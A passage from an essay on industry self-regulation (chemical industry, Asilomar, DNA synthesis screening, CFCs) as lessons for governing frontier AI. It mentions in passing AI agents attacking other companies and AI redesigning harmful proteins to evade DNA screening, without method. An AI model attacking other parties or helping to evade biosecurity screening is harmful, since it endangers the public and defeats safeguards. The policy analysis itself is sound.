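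The companies that joined were dirtier than others in the same line of business. King and Lenox suggest that poor performers had more to gain from the cover of membership. In one set of estimates, members then improved more slowly than non-members. When King and Lenox controlled for fixed differences between companies, the gap was no longer statistically significant, but they still found no benefit from membership. The industry's toxic emissions fell by nearly half over the period, but only non-members began to improve faster after 1990.

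Companies with unusually difficult plants might have joined to get help, which would make the programme look worse than it was. To separate the effect of membership from the kind of company that joins, Gamper-Rabindran and Finger (2013), in *Does industry self-regulation reduce pollution?*, used, among other things, conditions at a company's other plants that could influence its decision to join. An earlier draft gives the example of a company whose plant in New Jersey is under local pressure to cut pollution. That pressure may persuade the company to join, but it shouldn't directly affect emissions at its plant in Louisiana.

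The study covered 3,278 plants from 1988 to 2001 and found that membership raised a plant's toxicity-weighted pollution by 15.9% compared with an equivalent plant outside the programme. The average plant was cutting its pollution by 4% a year, so the increase was equal to more than three years of average cuts. A draft of the study used a smaller sample and measured pollution per employee, and most of its estimates showed no difference. The evidence that membership failed to reduce pollution is therefore stronger than the evidence for how much it raised it.

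Accidents, by contrast, seem to have fallen. Finger and Gamper-Rabindran (2013), in *Testing the effects of self-regulation on industrial accidents*, estimated that membership prevented about three serious accidents a year for every 100 plants, a reduction of 69.3%. The estimate is uncertain because a different statistical method gave a reduction of only 0.66 accidents per 100 plants, and the main result was significant only at the 10% level, a looser test than researchers usually apply.

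The two economists' slides, *Does industry self-regulation reduce industrial accidents?*, offer a good explanation for the difference. Preventing accidents often depends on management attention, and it saves a company money on liability and insurance. Cutting pollution usually takes expensive new equipment, and for many chemicals no law required it. So the programme may have helped companies do what was already in their interest and failed where compliance was costly.

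The association later made third-party certification compulsory, starting in 2005. *Third-Party Certification and the Effectiveness of Voluntary Pollution Abatement Programs* (Vidovic, Delgado and Khanna, 2019) compared 821 plants between 1996 and 2010 and found that certification had no discernible effect on emissions. *The effects of third party certification on voluntary self-regulation of accidents* (Li, Khanna and Vidovic, 2018) found no significant effect on accidents either. One likely reason is that the auditors certified how a company managed safety, not how much it polluted. The White House accord on AI has a similar weakness, because companies face no penalty for a bad audit.

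Responsible Care helped the chemical industry's reputation. *Good Fences Make Good Neighbors* (Barnett and King, 2008) found that an accident at one chemical company harmed others in the industry more after Bhopal than before, and that this harm shrank once the programme existed. Companies got some of the protection they wanted without cutting their pollution any faster than outsiders. An AI standards body could likewise reassure the public well before it made any model safer.

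By 2000, chemical industries in 45 countries had also adopted a version of the programme, according to Moffet, Bregha and Middelkoop, so international adoption is a poor measure of success. The association still publishes favourable results. *Responsible Care Environmental Performance By The Numbers 2024* reports nearly 1,200 audited facilities and a 14% fall in greenhouse gases relative to output since 2017, alongside a 2% rise in hazardous air pollutants from a larger number of reporting facilities. It does not compare members with companies outside the programme, which is how researchers discovered the problem.

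### Asilomar and the rules on genetic engineering

In July 1974 eleven American scientists led by Paul Berg asked biologists around the world to stop certain experiments that combined DNA from different organisms. Nobody had been hurt, but Berg's group worried that bacteria carrying genes for toxins, antibiotic resistance or tumour viruses might escape and infect people. As far as anyone knows, every laboratory complied.

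The pause lasted until February 1975, when about 140 people, mostly biologists, met at the Asilomar conference centre in California. They agreed to resume most of the work, with precautions matched to the estimated danger. Riskier experiments would need more secure laboratories and weakened bacteria that could not survive outside the lab, and scientists would put off the most dangerous experiments.

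In June 1976 the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main funder of American biomedical research, issued detailed guidelines based on these ideas. University committees checked compliance, and the NIH could withdraw a scientist's grants. Martin Cline of the University of California, Los Angeles, lost some of his funding after he tried gene therapy on two patients abroad in 1980 without his university's approval. The NIH had therefore attached a penalty to a voluntary standard within about 16 months of the meeting. It did so without a new law, as Congress considered several bills on the subject but passed none.

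The guidelines did not bind private companies that took no federal money. This mattered in 1978, when several teams were racing to make human insulin in bacteria. A Harvard team had to fly to a British military laboratory for facilities secure enough for its experiment. The young company Genentech and its academic partners built the insulin genes chemically, which largely avoided the restrictions, and succeeded first. Their method was safe, so no harm came of it. But a rule that covers only some competitors or methods favors competitors who fall outside it.

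Nobody has traced an outbreak of disease to these experiments, but that is weak evidence that the guidelines worked, because the danger turned out to be much smaller than Berg's group had feared and the NIH began to relax the rules within a few years. Asilomar succeeded mainly as a procedure in which scientists stopped before an accident, worked out precautions and handed them to an institution that could enforce them.

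The rules also spread to other countries, at least on paper. Britain set up an advisory group in 1976, and other countries borrowed from the American guidelines. Soviet biologists attended the Asilomar meeting, but at about the same time their government was building Biopreparat, a secret weapons programme that used genetic engineering to make germs more dangerous. Scientists' openness with one another did not expose what the Soviet state was doing, which is a good reason not to treat dialogue between Chinese and American AI experts as a check on either government.

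Amodei's plan resembles Asilomar in asking the people who understand a technology best to slow down before a disaster. But Berg's colleagues gave up only a few months of work, and few of them had investors. They also depended on funding from the NIH, which could enforce the resulting rules. Frontier developers raise most of their money privately, so no American agency has that power over them.

### Screening orders for DNA

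Many companies make DNA to order. In 2006 a Guardian journalist showed how little they checked by having a short piece of smallpox DNA delivered to a home address. In 2009 five manufacturers founded the International Gene Synthesis Consortium and adopted a shared screening protocol. Members compare each ordered gene with a database of dangerous pathogens and toxins, and check who the customer is. An expert reviews any order that looks suspicious. The consortium estimates that its members have about 80% of the world's commercial capacity for making genes.

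Two of the companies had proposed a cheaper, fully automatic check against a fixed list instead of expert review. The consortium required human experts only after critics objected and a rival group led by European companies published a code that required them. Competition between standards can therefore raise them, provided that customers and outside critics are paying attention.

Chinese companies take part, though no treaty obliges them to. GenScript, which does much of its manufacturing in Nanjing, was a founding member, and the Chinese genomics company BGI joined later. A company that sells to laboratories in many countries has commercial reasons to follow a standard its customers recognise, and screening doesn't stop it from growing or catching up with its rivals. This suggests that Chinese developers might accept common tests of AI models, which would require a similarly modest sacrifice.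 It is much weaker evidence that they would accept a limit on how fast they may advance.

The protocol's main weakness is that it is voluntary. A company outside the consortium can save money by not screening and can accept orders that members refuse. The incentive to skip screening has grown because DNA has become far cheaper to make while experts' time has not, so each review takes up a larger share of an order's price. Laboratories can also buy machines that make DNA on site, which removes the need to place an order.

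Even companies that screen orders can miss dangerous ones. With the FBI's knowledge, researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology placed disguised orders for fragments of the 1918 influenza virus. They reported in 2024 that 36 of 38 suppliers had sent the fragments. AI can also redesign a harmful protein so that screening software no longer recognises its gene. When Microsoft researchers discovered this, they worked with suppliers and software makers on a fix before publishing in 2025. The fix was incomplete, but they probably could not have organised it so quickly if the industry had not already been cooperating on screening.

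The US government has been slow to penalize suppliers that don't screen. Its 2010 guidance was voluntary. In 2024 the Biden administration decided that scientists with federal grants should buy only from suppliers that screen, which would have used research funding as leverage, much as the NIH did after Asilomar. In May 2025 President Trump ordered officials to replace that policy within 90 days, and they missed the deadline. Nobody has measured how many attacks screening has prevented. There is no known attack with made-to-order DNA, but there was none before 2009 either.

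### DuPont and the ozone treaty

Governments wrote the ozone treaty, but its success depended heavily on the attitude of DuPont, the largest producer of chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), chemicals used in refrigerators and spray cans. DuPont made about a quarter of the world's CFCs. In 1974 two chemists, Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland, warned that CFCs were destroying the ozone layer, which protects people from ultraviolet light. DuPont promised to stop making CFCs if credible evidence showed a danger to health, then spent more than a decade arguing that the evidence wasn't good enough.

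DuPont looked for substitutes for CFCs in the late 1970s, when regulation seemed likely, but largely gave up in the early 1980s, when it no longer did. In 1986 it resumed the search and supported an international limit on CFCs. Governments signed the Montreal Protocol in September 1987, agreeing to halve production of the main CFCs by the end of the 1990s. As late as 4 March 1988, DuPont's chairman, Richard Heckert, told three senators that the science did not justify dramatic cuts. Less than three weeks later, after a panel led by NASA found that ozone had already thinned over populated parts of the northern hemisphere, DuPont announced that it would stop making CFCs altogether.

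James Maxwell and Forrest Briscoe argued in a 1997 article, *There's Money in the Air*, that DuPont supported CFC regulation because it expected to profit. CFCs had become a cheap commodity that many companies could make. The substitutes would cost more, and few rivals had the research to produce them, but customers would not pay the higher price while CFCs were legal. An international ban would create a market for the substitutes and also bind European producers, who had gained ground after the United States alone banned most CFC sprays in 1978.

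This explains well why DuPont preferred a treaty to another American law, but not why Heckert wrote to senators that deep cuts were unnecessary, which a company eager for a ban would hardly have done. CFCs brought in only about 2% of DuPont's revenue, so it also had little to lose by changing its position. Most plausibly, the prospect of substitutes made a treaty tolerable, while the new evidence and the threat of lawsuits and public anger determined how deep a cut DuPont would accept.

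Governments had an easier decision on the Montreal Protocol than they face with AI. In 1988 the US Environmental Protection Agency estimated that the treaty's limits on ozone-depleting chemicals would cost the country $21 billion over the long run and bring benefits of $3,575 billion, mostly by preventing deaths from skin cancer. If the United States had made the same cuts alone, the benefits would still have been $1,363 billion, or 65 times the cost.

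Poorer countries had less reason to join the Montreal Protocol, so the treaty gave them ten extra years to comply and restricted members' trade in CFCs with countries that stayed out. In 1990, rich countries also agreed to a fund to pay for poorer countries' conversion to other chemicals. China, which had refused to sign in 1987, joined in 1991, after the fund was agreed. Every member of the United Nations has now ratified the treaty, and countries have phased out nearly 99% of the chemicals it bans.

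China's later record shows how much good measurement helps. In 2018 scientists reported that emissions of CFC-11 were rising again, although production had supposedly ended. The next year, a study led by Matthew Rigby used air samples from South Korea and Japan to trace at least 40 to 60% of the increase to eastern China. Chinese authorities cracked down, and emissions soon fell. Scientists had found the cheating without entering any Chinese factories, but nobody can detect cheating in AI research from a distance like this.

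### Where frontier AI fits

| | Would one producer's failure hurt the rest? | Who could punish a breach? | Did compliance pay? | Could outsiders measure the result? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Nuclear power** | Yes, it could close every plant | The regulator, the insurer and company boards | Often, through fewer shutdowns | Yes |
| **Chemicals** | Yes, through a shared reputation | In practice, hardly anyone | For accidents more than for pollution | Yes, because the law required reports |
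| **Genetic engineering** | Yes, it could have led to strict laws | The main funder | Yes, for scientists who needed grants | Partly |
| **DNA synthesis** | Probably | Hardly anyone | Only with customers who cared | Only with test orders |
| **CFCs** | Yes, every producer faced the same ban | Governments, through trade restrictions | Yes, for makers of substitutes | Yes, from air samples |
| **Frontier AI** | Uncertain | States and the EU, for some promises | For reliability and security, but not for a long slowdown | Poorly |

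AI developers share a reputation to some extent. Nash's study of American trade associations' environmental codes finds that they appeared in industries the public distrusted or thought inherently unsafe. Most Americans now worry about AI, and the Hugging Face incident alarmed people at rival companies too. But a shared reputation restrains companies only if the public could do without all of them, a point Taylor and Wolak make about banks. Utilities feared that an accident would end nuclear power, because there are other ways to make electricity. Banks had no such fear before 2008, because the economy can't run without them. AI companies are trying to become as indispensable as banks, and the more they succeed, the less each has to fear from a rival's accident.

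Frontier developers also compete far more than nuclear utilities did. When INPO began, most utilities had regional monopolies and regulators set their prices, so a company gained little by skimping on safety and lost little by teaching others how to run a plant. Taylor and Wolak worried in 2012 that this was changing. By then, many reactors sold power at market prices, which averaged $50 to $60 per megawatt-hour but could reach $3,000 when supplies were short, and an owner might be tempted to keep a plant running despite doubts about its safety. Frontier developers face a similar temptation all the time, with much more money at stake.

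INPO succeeded with a regulator behind it, while Responsible Care had no regulator willing to enforce its codes and achieved little on pollution. King and Lenox draw the same contrast and suggest that self-regulation needs penalties from "informed outsiders". They add that competition law limits how far an industry body can punish its members, a limit that would apply to the AI companies too. The planned standards authority therefore looks more like Responsible Care than INPO. It could become more like INPO without action by Congress if insurers charged developers with poor assessments more, or if large customers refused to buy from them. Adopting OpenAI's suggestion that federal agencies use only frontier models with a recognised evaluation would also help, though the government buys too small a share of AI to have the NIH's influence.

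The difference between accidents and pollution in the chemical industry is the most useful guide to which AI rules could work without strong penalties. A developer that stops its agents from attacking other companies, or protects its model weights from theft, avoids lawsuits and keeps its customers. An industry body could probably improve such practices by sharing methods and embarrassing the worst performers. A long slowdown is more like cutting pollution, because the company loses revenue while most of the benefit goes to people outside it. None of the five cases suggests that companies would maintain a slowdown for years without a government to enforce it.

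DuPont could support a ban on CFCs because it had substitutes to sell. A frontier developer such as Anthropic or OpenAI has no obvious equivalent, but it could profit from a safety standard that required safeguards its rivals had not yet developed. Critics would call that regulatory capture, and they would be partly right, but the ozone layer is recovering even though DuPont profited from the ban. The ban worked because DuPont's substitutes did far less damage to ozone. Before a government gives AI companies a similar advantage, it should have independent evidence that the required safeguards reduce the danger.

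The Montreal Protocol also treated countries that were behind more generously than the companies would treat China. It gave them more time and money, and it restricted trade only with countries that refused to join. Anthropic and OpenAI want to restrict chip sales to China whether or not it accepts safety rules. Montreal's terms were safe to offer because a country that caught up in refrigeration threatened nobody, and the United States might not accept the same terms for AI. But export controls that China could escape by joining a safety agreement would be closer to the Montreal model, and to the deal that Goldstein and Salib propose, than anything the companies have offered.

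Rules for AI would also have to change much faster than INPO's did. Andrew King's *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?*, from the Tuck School of Business, lists a forum for revising the rules among the features of effective programmes, along with an outside threat and impartial checks. INPO had decades to refine its inspections of a few slow-changing reactor designs. Frontier developers release new models every few months, and a test that was adequate for one may miss the dangers of the next. Hassabis's proposal to update the tests about every three months is sensible, though the tests would need supporting evidence as well as new questions.

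That evidence will be hard to get. Without a federal law that made every plant, member or not, report its emissions to the public, researchers could not have shown that Responsible Care wasn't reducing pollution. A similar law for AI incidents would let outsiders see whether members of a standards authority behaved better than other developers. But there are only about five frontier developers to compare, whereas King and Lenox studied 3,606 plants. With so few, the reports would have to describe each incident in enough detail for outsiders to judge whether the industry's rules would have prevented it.
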